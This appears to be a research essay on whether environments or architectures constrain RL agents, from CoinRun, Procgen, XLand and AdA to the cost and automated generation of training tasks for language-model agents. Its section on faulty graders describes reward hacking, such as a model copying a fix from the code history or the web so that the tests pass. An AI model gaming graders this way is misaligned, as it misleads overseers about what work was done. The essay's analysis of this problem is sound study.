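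|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8% | 66.6% | 1.0 |
| 500 | 70.5% | 80.3% | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 75.6% | 90.9% | 2.7 |
| 4,000 | 78.4% | 95.9% | 5.2 |
| 16,000 | 87.6% | 97.8% | 5.6 |
| Unlimited | 90.0% | 98.3% | 5.8 |

With 100 training levels, the better network gave no advantage on new levels. Both networks solved over 99% of the levels they had trained on but failed a third of the new ones, so they had largely memorised the training levels. Going from 100 levels to 4,000 raised the older network's score on new levels by about 12 points. Changing both the levels and the network raised the score by 29, so the interaction is about +18 points. This matches the complements row of the invented table, except that more levels helped somewhat on their own.

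Beyond 4,000 levels the gap between the networks shrinks from 17.5 points to about 8, but the deeper network had almost no room left to improve. The older network still failed between five and six times as often (last column), so the smaller gap doesn't show that more levels made up for its weakness.

The binding constraint therefore depends on how many training levels and which network the researcher starts with. At 100 levels, the environment was the constraint. At 500 levels with the older network, doubling the number of levels added 2 points, while switching to the deeper network added nearly 10. The deeper network also did as well with 2,000 levels as the older one did with an unlimited supply, about two million different levels over the training run.

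Agents needed far more training levels in harder games. In randomly generated mazes, an agent with the deeper network and a memory solved 68% of unseen mazes after training on 1,000 of them, and needed 128,000 to reach 99%. In a larger version of CoinRun, with coins scattered over many platforms, agents were still improving at 400,000 levels. They also became better at their training levels as the number grew from 1,600 to unlimited, although each level then came up less often. Cobbe and colleagues think agents learn skills on the easier levels in a large set that carry over to the harder ones.

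They also tested regularisation. Ngo expected it to help but didn't know how much. On 500 levels, penalising large weights, randomly switching off parts of the network and covering patches of the screen all reduced memorisation. Combining several of these methods was only slightly better than using one. Randomness helped more than any of these methods. Overriding some of the agent's moves with random ones, which changes the environment, gave about the same improvement as rewarding the agent for staying unpredictable, which changes the algorithm.

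### Whether Procgen was short of levels

In a comment on *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, Gwern claimed that too little variation between levels was not why agents did badly at Procgen. Procgen, which extended CoinRun to 16 games, makes it possible to check this claim. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones. Closing that gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

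So the number of levels mattered a great deal. The recommended test of generalisation allows 500 training levels, a number the team chose because generalisation only begins to appear at about that point. Agents do badly on the test in large part because they train on too few levels. But Gwern is right that no shortage of levels was holding back the field. Procgen can generate unlimited levels, so anyone who wanted 10,000 could have them for free.

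The choice of network also mattered. The team compared four networks on 500 levels and on the full range: the older Atari network and three versions of the deeper one, the largest of which had about 16 times as many weights as the smallest. Larger networks learned faster and generalised better. The Atari network almost completely failed to learn, even on the full range of levels, so Gwern's claim would be correct in the strongest sense for someone using that network.

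In another experiment, agents played levels in a fixed order, moving on to the next level only after finishing the last, roughly as in an Atari game. They became competent at the first several levels, but tests on levels in random order showed that the same agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. This is a reason to be careful about treating Atari records as evidence of general skill.

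Variety also made exploration easier. When trained on a single difficult level, the standard agent scored zero after 200 million steps in all eight games where the team tried this. It learned those games when trained on many levels, because some were easy enough to solve by luck. Easier levels might also have reduced the need for novelty bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge.

In these experiments the levels vary, but each Procgen agent trains on only one game. No number of CoinRun levels will teach an agent to navigate a maze. Someone who thinks environments are the constraint on AGI would also want to know what happens when the games vary.

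### Generating the games as well

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, an environment built at DeepMind. Each XLand task combines a *world* (a 3D landscape with objects in it), a *game* (a goal for each player) and the other players. A program generates the landscapes and goals. The agent sees the world from its own viewpoint and receives a description of its goal.

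Goals combine simple relations such as near, on, seeing and holding. A player might have to "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it". In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see an opponent whose goal is not to be seen. About 200 basic relations, combined into goals with up to three alternatives of three relations each, give more than 10^37 different two-player games.

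That number overstates how much the games differ. XLand's objects come in three colours and four shapes, and replacing purple with yellow makes a new game that requires the same skills. Stooke and colleagues themselves treat recoloured goals as equally hard when they measure how evenly matched the players in a game are.

Still, the agents learned more than a Procgen agent could. They trained on about 700,000 games, none of them Capture the Flag, and could then play a version of it. They earned at least some reward on every test task that a person can solve, which is a low bar but covers a wide range of tasks. With half an hour of further training on a new task, they often improved dramatically, while agents trained from scratch often failed completely. The training process had to keep choosing new tasks to suit the agents' current abilities, because a fixed mixture of tasks had not been enough.

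### AdA

DeepMind's next project came closest to the ideal test. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added rules to XLand that change what happens when objects meet. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent, AdA, often can't see these rules and has to discover them by experiment.

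AdA gets several tries at each task. The world resets between tries, but the agent keeps its memory. Its weights don't change during a test, so any improvement comes from that memory. AdA did better with more tries on over 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved across tries about as quickly as human players did.

#### Larger networks and more tasks

The comparison most like the two-by-two test comes from Bauer and colleagues, who trained Transformers with 23 million and 75 million weights on pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks. All four agents trained for 25 billion steps. Both networks did better on unseen tasks when trained on the larger pool, and the larger network gained more from it, most clearly on the tasks that the agents found hardest. This is a positive interaction between environment and architecture, with most other things held fixed.

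There are some complications:

- **Compute.** The larger network used about 2.4 times as much compute per step, so part of its advantage comes from compute. In a separate comparison at equal total compute, performance peaked at about 57 million weights and then fell.
- **Repetition.** Each agent was compared from a single random start, though Bauer and colleagues had seen little variation between runs.
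- **What "more tasks" means.** AdA plays each training task for 30 episodes of up to six tries, so 25 billion steps are enough for only a million or so different tasks. Neither pool would have come close to running out. The smaller one paired 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and the larger one paired 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. An agent using the smaller pool would therefore have met each world in around 300 tasks, compared with about 25 in the larger pool.

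The last point suggests that the benefit came from repeating worlds and games less often. Bauer and colleagues suspect that large networks are especially prone to overfitting a small pool, which is consistent with that explanation. The experiment can't show whether new worlds or new games helped more, because their numbers increased together.

Bauer and colleagues also tried making the tasks more complex without increasing their number. In the simpler version, every task took place in the same empty room, with 5,000 different arrangements of objects to keep the number of tasks roughly equal. Performance in that room began to fall once networks exceeded 42 million weights, while in varied landscapes it kept rising up to at least 75 million. The two groups of agents had learned from different teachers early in training, and Bauer and colleagues say they can't separate that effect from the effect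 of complexity. The comparison is therefore not strong evidence that simple environments limit the benefit of a larger network.

#### More memory and more tries

A second experiment varied both the task, by allowing a maximum of either 6 or 24 tries during training, and the network, by letting the agent remember either 1,800 or 7,200 steps back. The longer memory used hardly any extra compute because it stored only every fourth step.

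A longer memory did not help an agent trained on at most six tries. Training on up to 24 tries helped even with the short memory, and the agent with both the longer memory and up to 24 tries did best. The earlier example of a network that remembers an hour but only plays Breakout is therefore fairly realistic.

#### The kind of network, and the order of tasks

The kind of memory mattered as well as its length. Bauer and colleagues held the tasks and the total number of weights fixed and compared a Transformer with a plain recurrent network, which carries its memory forward in a single summary that it keeps rewriting. The recurrent network failed to adapt from one try to the next. Adding *attention*, which lets a network look back at particular stored moments, recovered most of the Transformer's performance. This is a clear example for Byrnes's side of the argument, because even with billions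 of tasks available, whether a network could learn much from experience within a test depended on its architecture.

The choice of tasks from the pool also had a large effect. Most randomly chosen tasks are too hard or too easy to teach the agent much. One selection method tested each candidate task on both AdA and an agent that does nothing. It used the task for training only if the agent that does nothing scored badly and AdA's scores varied without being consistently high. Another method repeatedly trained AdA on the tasks where its predictions of its own reward were least accurate. Both methods worked much better than random selection from the same pool.

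It isn't obvious whether to credit the environment or the algorithm for gains from task selection. Selection gives the agent a better set of tasks, as improving the environment would, but nobody has built any new ones. Counting it as part of the algorithm seems more sensible, because it reduces the number of tasks an agent needs, much as better learning does.

A Transformer with 265 million weights trained from scratch did much worse than one with 23 million. But it clearly overtook the smaller network when it spent its first 4 billion steps learning partly from a trained small one. The large network needed a better way to start training, and testing it only from scratch would have led to the conclusion that architecture was not the constraint.

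### Better networks for the same games

Larger networks often fail in reinforcement learning, which makes it easy to underestimate architecture. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traced much of this failure to the connection between the encoder and the dense layers. In a typical Atari network, the encoder turns the screen into a stack of small grids called feature maps, and the dense layers use them to choose a move. The standard design connects every number in every grid to every unit in the first dense layer.

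If 32 grids of 10 by 10 numbers are fully connected to 512 units, the connection has 32 × 100 × 512 weights, or about 1.6 million. Sokar and Castro replaced each grid with its average, a method known as global average pooling. That leaves only 32 numbers to connect to the units, which requires about 16,000 weights.

They tested this on 20 Atari games and then on 60, without changing the games. When they widened only the troublesome connection in the standard network, performance fell nearly as much as when they widened the whole network. With averaging, widening the network improved scores. This is somewhat surprising because averaging discards most of the information about where things are on the screen. They also found that many units in the first dense layer of the widened standard network had stopped responding to any input, and that the network often attended to irrelevant background.

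Other researchers had improved large networks with more elaborate designs, such as splitting a layer into experts or removing most of its weights during training. Sokar and Castro argue that these designs worked mainly because they also narrowed this connection. The result supports Gwern's view of Atari, because the usual networks could not learn everything there was to learn from the games. It also shows that adding weights is a poor way to test whether architecture is the constraint, since extra weights can help or hurt depending on how the weights are connected.

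Network depth is another possibility. Gwern's *'RL scaling' directory* lists a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*. According to the paper's subtitle, greater depth can enable new goal-reaching capabilities. DeepMind's original Breakout network had four layers, including the output layer. If networks as deep as Wang's help in familiar simulated tasks, then researchers were far from getting all they could out of those tasks.

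However, these experiments change only the network, so they fill in just two of the four cells in the table. They can't show whether the new networks would improve performance more in a richer environment.

### One physics and a short list of goals

Critics questioned whether XLand's results bear on AGI. They objected that all its tasks share the same laws of physics, so an agent that copes with a new task has already encountered almost everything in it. Stooke and colleagues designed the tasks this way deliberately. Players always have the same controls, objects always move in similar ways, and every landscape uses the same few building blocks.

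The goals are also narrow. Joining relations with "and", "or" and "not" can produce an enormous number of combinations, but the reward depends only on the current state of the world. The goal language therefore cannot directly reward an agent for doing one thing and then another, let alone for writing a clear explanation or keeping a promise.

One defence is that our ancestors also evolved under a single physics and became intelligent without practice in other universes, so perhaps an AI can too. This is a fair point about the basic laws. But people also learned to smelt bronze and build rockets, which their ancestors' surroundings had never required, and the dispute is about that kind of transfer.

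AdA partly answers the objection, because its hidden rules differ between tasks. Finding out which objects combine and which combinations ruin the experiment resembles a toy version of chemistry. Yet the rules all have the same form, in which some objects vanish and others may appear when a condition holds. AdA also failed where it had little relevant training. In one hand-designed task, touching either of two objects destroys it, so the player has to use a third to push them together. AdA couldn't solve this task, although people could. Bauer and colleagues note that using one object as a tool to move another is extremely rare in XLand. In some tasks, even a human demonstration did not help AdA overcome the limits of its training. The earlier XLand agents had a similar weakness. They walked into a chasm and got stuck because their training worlds had never contained a place they couldn't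 leave.

Ngo would predict these failures. The agents became general across the range of situations that training required, but less so at the edges of that range. They are still much more general than chess programs, since one set of weights can handle tasks that nobody planned for individually. This is a small step towards the easy end of Ngo's spectrum between easy and hard paths.

A stronger test would be to train the AdA agents from the small and large task pools for the same short period on something unrelated, such as Procgen. If the agent from the larger pool learned faster there, more varied tasks would have improved its general ability to learn, but if its advantage disappeared, it would have learned more about XLand.

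### An exchange rate between tasks and networks

Researchers would learn more from testing a range of environments and networks than from comparing only four combinations. After XLand appeared, *Proposal*, a post by Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner, suggested looking for *scaling laws* of generalisation, formulas that predict how much compute an agent needs to cope with unseen tasks of a given complexity. They would keep the training algorithm the same while varying the complexity of the environment, the size of the network, the compute and the amount of experience. A successful agent would have to pass a threshold on nearly every test task, because a high average can hide complete failure on some of them.

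The hard part is measuring complexity. Meulemans and colleagues begin with the number of possible *policies*, meaning complete rules for what to do. An agent that picks one of A actions in each of S situations, in each of G games, has

A^(S × G)

policies to choose from. With 10 actions, 3 situations and 2 games, that is 10^6, or a million. Doubling the actions gives 20^6, or 64 million, while doubling the games gives 10^12, a trillion. On this measure, adding games makes the problem harder much faster than adding actions does. They recognise that it is probably a severe overestimate, because real networks treat similar situations alike and don't learn a separate response to each.

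DeepMind had not released XLand, and training in it was expensive, so the proposal also included a cheaper version in two-dimensional worlds. One commenter wanted to know the more basic "exchange rate" between the diversity of problems and the number of examples of each, but admitted that nobody can say precisely what makes one collection of problems more diverse than another. The proposed workaround was to generate practice data from a known number of small random programs, so that researchers could at least quantify diversity.

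CoinRun gives a rough measure of how far a better network can substitute for more training levels. With 500 training levels, the deeper network solved 80% of unseen levels, and the older one needed between 4,000 and 8,000 to match it. In this range, switching to the deeper network helped about as much as training on ten times as many levels. At the extremes, neither input could substitute for the other. With 100 training levels, neither network solved more than 67% of unseen levels. Even with an unlimited supply of training levels, the older network reached only 90% within the training time. Either input can therefore limit performance, but a researcher who tested only the middle of the range would not see this.

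This pattern has good support in small simulated worlds. The largest version of AdA had 533 million weights, about a three-hundredth of GPT-3's, and none of these agents was pretrained on text. The test tasks came from the same generators as the training tasks, or from people who designed new tasks with the same parts. Complementarity probably persists in larger systems, because a network of any size can learn only what its tasks require and what it is able to learn. But the point at which either the environment or the architecture limits performance could be very different for a model pretrained on much of the internet.

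In CoinRun, finding that point takes very little work, because a researcher can generate another thousand levels and train again. For an agent that does office work, someone first has to build a simulated office to train it in.

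## What training environments for language-model agents cost and whether machines can make them

Software work is the easiest office work to simulate, because programmers keep detailed records of what they changed and why. Many of those records are public on GitHub, a website where people share code.

### One coding task, from prompt to grader

Suppose a small program for reading dates has a bug, and takes "3 May 29" to mean 1929. A user reported it, and a programmer fixed it and added some tests. To turn this episode into a training task, an engineer rewinds the code to just before the fix and puts it in a *container*, a sealed virtual computer with everything the program needs to run. An attempt at the task has four stages:

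1. **Prompt.** The model receives the user's report and an instruction to fix the bug.
2. **Actions.** The model types commands to search files, edit code and run the program. The container carries out each command and returns the output, often for dozens of turns.
3. **Grading.** Once the model signals that it has finished, the grader runs two groups of tests. One group failed before the programmer's fix and should now pass. The other passed all along and should still pass, which catches a model that fixes one thing and breaks another.
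4. **Reward.** The attempt earns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

Scripts can do most of the preparation. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the pipeline behind SWE-rebench, a public collection of such tasks. The pipeline starts with about 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 projects and keeps those that the project accepted, that describe the problem well enough and that add or alter tests. A language model reads each project's files to work out how to install it. A script then runs the tests before and after the human fix to confirm that the fix makes them pass. This process yields 21,336 tasks, fewer than one for every twenty proposed changes.

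SWE-smith, another pipeline, gets more tasks out of each project by adding bugs to working code. A language model introduces a subtle error, or a simple rule swaps the two branches of an if-else statement, and the result becomes a task if at least one existing test now fails. Kourabi and Patel expect the leading labs combine both methods. They also believe buyers are acquiring defunct startups just for private code that nobody else can train on.

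### When every attempt gets the same score

A task can work perfectly and still be useless to a particular model, since a group of attempts that all fail or all succeed teaches it nothing. For a task with pass rate p, the chance that a group of 64 contains at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^64

At a pass rate of 2%, about 73% of groups contain a success. At 0.1%, only about 6% do, so a lab would have to run around 16 groups, or over 1,000 attempts, for each group the model could learn from.

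The people who talked to Barber and Denain use rules of thumb that fit this arithmetic. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task with a pass rate of zero may also be impossible rather than hard, and the buyer can't tell which unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. A lab might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, so it needs new tasks as its model improves. One person suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since those at 0% become learnable as the model improves.

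Partial credit can make some otherwise unusable tasks useful for training. For *SETA*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 4,567 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal. They rewarded each attempt with the share of tests it passed, plus a bonus of 0.2 for passing them all, so an attempt that passes three tests out of five scores higher than one that passes two, even though both fail the task. The share of tasks on which the rewards varied enough to be useful rose from 49% to 86%.

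### What tasks cost

Barber and Denain published their interviews in January 2026. Their figures, and one price they take from Kourabi and Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, are approximate:

| What a lab buys | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One especially complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
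| A supplier's contract for one quarter | Often six or seven figures |

Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much. One copy of a website or an office program can support hundreds of tasks. If a $300,000 copy of Slack supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each.

In September 2025 *The Information* reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with the $19 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on R&D compute in 2026. The figures come from different companies, and Anthropic's was only under discussion, but compute is clearly the larger expense. Later totals are hard to find. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) still cites budgets of over $1 billion a year, and adds that startups have raised nine-figure sums to supply the labs.

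Tasks may be scarce even though they take up a small share of the budget, because the interviews suggest that labs can't easily get more of them by paying more. One founder said the only limit on revenue was the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality. Another said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. Contractors have to stay motivated, and some may secretly use a language model to do the job. A lab researcher complained that vendors sell many buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. Most of the interviewees make or sell environments, so they have some interest in describing the work as difficult, but the buyers among them agreed that it is.

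Mathematics tasks are the easiest to produce because they need only a question and an answer, but one founder said practice on them carries over less well to other abilities. Ngo would not be surprised if the cheapest tasks also taught the narrowest skills.

### Graders that get it wrong

The interviewees' main concern was *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task's author intended. In the date example, the project's saved history may still contain the programmer's fix, which the model can look up and copy. It might also find the fix on the web. Suppliers need many rounds of checking to close such loopholes.

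Hard tasks are especially vulnerable to cheating. If a model solves a task honestly in one attempt out of 1,000 but cheats successfully in one out of 100, about ten of every eleven rewarded attempts will be cheats. Each cheat will also change the model a lot, because the algorithm reinforces rare successes most strongly.

Graders can also reject good work. Shen and colleagues found tests that enforced a convention missing from the instructions. Their pipeline checked that the tests failed when an agent did nothing and passed when a script ran the reference solution. Neither check catches a hidden convention, because the same model wrote the solution and the tests and used the same convention in both. The team therefore had another model review the tasks on which every attempt had failed, and discarded the 94 it found to have design flaws, about 2% of the collection.

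Public collections may be much worse, at least for a strong model. For *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent gathered 47,678 free terminal environments from the web and kept only 127. They required a working reference solution, a sound grader, and a task that Claude Opus 5 solved in at most four of eight attempts and that took it at least 30 turns on average. Many of the rejected tasks were probably fine but too easy, though Fan and colleagues don't report how many failed each requirement.

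### Mechanize's two estimates

Mechanize, a startup that builds and sells training environments, has tried to calculate how much the labs ought to want. In August 2025 its founders, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the computing cost of training on one task:

1. A single attempt would soon take about 500,000 tokens. Attempts at the time took about 100,000, and the length was growing fivefold a year.
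2. At $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged for Grok 4's output, an attempt costs $7.50.
3. A group of 64 attempts costs $480.
4. If a lab uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400.

They conclude that saving money on the task itself makes little sense, like putting cheap tires on a Ferrari. Their reasoning is sound, though limited. If one cheap task in three is broken and each broken task wastes $2,400 of compute, spending up to $800 per task to find the broken ones is worthwhile. Poorly chosen difficulty is also expensive. If each group of attempts costs $480, getting a group with at least one success costs about $660 on average when the pass rate is 2%, and about $7,700 when it is 0.1%.

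The inputs are less reliable. Grok 4's price includes xAI's profit, although Erdil and colleagues reply that a lab gives up that profit when it uses its chips for training. They take the group size of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek describes groups of 16 for R1-Zero, which would reduce the total to $600. They also predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task and turn away from machine-generated tasks. Five months later, the usual price was still $200 to $2,000. Mechanize sells expensive tasks made by experts, so it had a commercial interest in both predictions.

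In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) also estimate how long a person would need to do all the tasks used in reinforcement learning if labs spent as much compute on it as on pretraining. DeepSeek-R1 was trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years at five minutes each, working without a break. Its reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 operations. Matching pretraining would take about 6 × 10^26, a thousand times more, and so about 6,000 years of tasks. They give 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude, about as much work as went into Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V.

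Six thousand years is the time a person would need to do the tasks, which could be very different from the time needed to build them. The estimate also holds only if a lab repeats each task about as often as DeepSeek did. Six thousand years is a little over 50 million hours, or about 6.6 million tasks that each take a person eight hours. At $1,000 per task, they would cost $6.6 billion. A leading lab could conceivably pay that, but it would no longer be a minor expense compared with compute.

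A shortage of good tasks can waste compute without leaving any chips idle, because a lab can keep all its chips busy on tasks that are too easy, too hard or broken. Barber and Denain describe the risk in these terms and call the creation of tasks a key bottleneck. Gwern doubted that tasks could ever be scarcer than computing power, but he was right only in the sense that no lab has idle chips for lack of something to train on.

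Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from training after pretraining. If they are right, OpenAI improved its models substantially without a new base model. But it used both more tasks and more compute, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

### Letting agents set the tasks

Researchers were trying to automate the supply of tasks well before language models could write them. The simplest way is to let agents compete, as in Go. In games with more than one role, each side's new strategy gives the other side a new problem, and researchers call the resulting series of problems a *multi-agent curriculum*. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps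 away first. Competition created these problems without anyone designing them, but only within an environment whose physics, boxes and ramps the designers had supplied.

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) lets the surroundings change too. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on a collection of obstacle courses, each paired with a walker that is learning to cross it. POET makes new courses by randomly altering old ones. It also tries walkers on courses other than their own, because a skill learned on one course may be what a walker needs to cross another. *Enhanced POET* (2020) describes the goal as a process that keeps inventing and solving new challenges for as long as it has enough computation.

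POET pays for its variety with a lot of wasted work. It has to create many courses, test all the walkers on each and throw out those that fall outside limits chosen by hand. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, wanted a method that would find the right difficulty by itself. Rewarding a network for building mazes that the learner fails doesn't work, because the easiest way to make a learner fail is to wall off the goal. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second learner, called the antagonist, and rewards the maze builder for the difference between the two:

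regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

U is the reward that an agent collects in the maze, and the protagonist is the agent the researchers want to train. The builder gets no reward when both agents do equally well, including when the goal is unreachable and both score 0. If the antagonist gets through quickly and scores 0.8 while the protagonist scores 0, the builder's reward is 0.8. In a longer maze where the antagonist scores 0.5 because it takes more time, and the protagonist still scores 0, the builder's reward is only 0.5. The builder therefore does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve, and once the protagonist has learned that one, the builder has to find a harder one.

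Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists on layouts that people had designed. In one labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents trained against a purely hostile builder and none for agents trained on random layouts. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two groups in none. The same kind of agent thus learned noticeably more from better-chosen environments, although it still failed most of the time. The builder could choose only where to put the start, the goal and the blocks, so it could not create new kinds of objects.

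### Copying existing software

Barnett and colleagues propose *replication training*, which avoids the need to invent tasks. A model receives a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write its own version. The grader runs both programs on the same inputs and checks that they behave identically. An obscure encryption tool would be a good first target, and later targets could include websites, professional software and games.

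Like pretraining, the idea reuses something people made for other reasons. An enormous amount of software already exists, and the original program provides the right answers. The tasks can also be very long without becoming vague, so they could train a model to follow instructions exactly and recover from its own mistakes on work that would take people months.

Barnett and colleagues admit that good tests would still take considerable engineering, and that programmers rarely have to copy anything exactly. By their account, replication would supply many environments of one kind, and they doubt that training on these would automate all work, because a model could become an excellent coder without learning to manage a project or decide what to build.

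### Environments written by language models

A language model can write the instructions, the container and the grader itself. Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, produced 3,255 tasks this way, with no human annotation. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A model writes a request of the kind a user might make, such as sorting out some log files. A random draw of topic, complexity and setting keeps the requests varied. The model also writes down the exact files and results that the grader will need, which the trained agent never sees.
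2. The model builds the container and tests that everything is in place. It gets up to three rounds to repair mistakes.
3. It writes the tests for the finished work and confirms that they fail at the start.
4. OpenAI's o3 attempts the task 16 times. The task stays if at least one attempt succeeds.

The last step removed about half of the candidates and left only tasks that o3 could solve. On roughly half of the remaining tasks, o3 succeeded all 16 times, so a model as strong as o3 could learn little from that half.

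Training on these tasks made smaller models much better at new tasks from the same pipeline. Qwen2.5-7B's pass rate rose from 10.7% to 53.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks written by people, its pass rate rose only from 2.2% to 3.4%, or one more task. The best of the three models that Gandhi and colleagues trained went from 1.1% to 6.7%. About half of that model's complete failures ended early with a wrong solution, often in fields such as code-breaking or bioinformatics, where it lacked knowledge that more practice at file management wouldn't provide. Gandhi and colleagues open their paper by calling environments the bottleneck for self-improving agents, but on those tasks the bottleneck was the model's prior knowledge.

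#### Adjusting the difficulty

Shen and colleagues based their tasks on real questions from sites such as Stack Overflow, then rewrote many of them to suit the model being trained. Making hard tasks easier raised the median share of tests passed from 6% to 38%, and making easy tasks harder lowered it from 83% to 69%. However, 40% of the tasks meant to become harder did not.

Fan and colleagues start from a good task and make it harder in up to 15 stages. At each stage, a group of language-model agents adds steps, moves part of the task to a less familiar situation, or requires a rarer skill. Each new version must come with a working solution. During training, a model moves on to the next version only after it succeeds in more than six of eight attempts.

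Their experiment is one of the better tests of environments in this field because it kept the number of training environments fixed and had Claude Opus 5 write all of them. Qwen3.6-27B reached 71.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with this method, 62.9% with new tasks aimed at its own earlier failures, and 60.0% with tasks made by joining several difficult ones together. Each figure is the best of about twenty checkpoints on the test itself, which inflates all three scores. Still, with the same network and the same number of tasks, changing how the tasks were made raised the score about nine points above the second-best method.

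SPADE goes further and trains the task writer. One model alternates between two roles. As designer, it writes a small interactive world as a Python program, together with a hint. As agent, it plays in that world both with and without the hint. The designer's reward includes a new form of regret:

regret = average reward with the hint − average reward without it

The hint replaces PAIRED's antagonist. If the agent fails even with the hint, the world is probably too hard or broken, and if it succeeds without the hint, it has nothing left to learn there. In one world that Liu and colleagues describe, the average reward rose from 0 without the hint to 1 with it. In practice, regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on how often the agent wins, and is highest when it wins 40% to 60% of the time.

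Over a full run, the designer writes up to about 2,400 games. Training on them raised Qwen3-30B's average on eight unseen tests from 50.2 to 58.3. Training on either RLVE, a fixed set of 400 human-engineered environments, or a fixed pool of games written by the stronger model GPT-5.5 raised it to 53.0. The designer's games improved scores by an average of about 13 points on the four reasoning-puzzle tests, which most resemble the games, and about 3 points on the four tests of mathematics, science and programming.

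#### More than 10,000 sets of tools

The largest of these projects is from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Its *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model with 560 billion weights in more than 10,000 environments from over 20 fields, with up to 32,000 copies of them running at once. From a short description of a field, a pipeline writes more than 60 software tools and the databases behind them, and it succeeds more than 95% of the time. It then picks a chain of tools that work together, fills in the data they need, and writes a task that requires the chain.

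Adding further tools to make the environment more complex takes particular care. A tool for cancelling bookings, for example, works only if the database contains bookings. If it doesn't, an agent can do everything right and still fail, and training then teaches it to avoid the correct method. The pipeline therefore adds a tool only when everything it depends on already exists.

#### How much carries over

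The table shows results on tests not used in training. The models and tests differ from row to row, so the gains aren't directly comparable.

| Source | Training environments | Model | Unseen test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | 3,255 | Qwen2.5-7B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Shen and colleagues | 4,567 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40% | 43% |
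| Fan and colleagues | 500 tasks, each revised up to 15 times | Qwen3.6-27B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 57.1% | 71.5% |
| Meituan | Over 10,000 | LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | τ²-bench (customer service with tools) | 78.8% | 88.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | Up to about 2,400 | Qwen3-30B | Average of eight tests | 50.2 | 58.3 |

Machine-made environments can improve performance on tests that people wrote. The gap between the second and third rows suggests that the number of environments matters less than whether they suit the model. Meituan's result shows that many synthetic environments can help even a very large model, but not that 10,000 helped more than 1,000 would have.

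SPADE's gains also grew with the size of the model, from 5.2 points for the smallest to 8.1 for the largest. Training on a fixed pool of games each model had written for itself added only about one point at every size. The pattern resembles CoinRun's, where a better network gained more from better environments, but here the larger model also wrote its own games, probably better ones, so the network and the environments improved together.

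### Sameness and tidiness

A model that keeps writing tasks tends to repeat itself. Liu and colleagues normally give the designer model a different document each time, drawn from web pages, forums and textbooks. When they took the documents away, a measure of the number of distinct environments per hundred fell from 68 to 4, and the designer once wrote the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. The variety in SPADE's environments therefore comes largely from human writing. This variety is useful, since training on six kinds of skill instead of two raised the final average from 53.7 to 58.3.

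Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that the phrase "environment scaling" covers three different things: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and adding worlds with different rules. They think only the third trains an agent to cope with an unfamiliar world. Two worlds count as different if an agent could tell them apart by acting in them, regardless of their code. By this standard, Endless Terminals is mostly a large set of tasks in one world, because every task uses the same command line. Meituan's sets of tools are closer to new worlds.

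Zhang and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, and they accept that more tasks may be enough for an agent whose environment never changes. Their distinction between tasks and environments still helps in judging Ngo's worry. A company that wants a good terminal agent can keep adding terminal tasks, but for AGI the number of different environments matters more, and counting tasks is a poor way to measure it.

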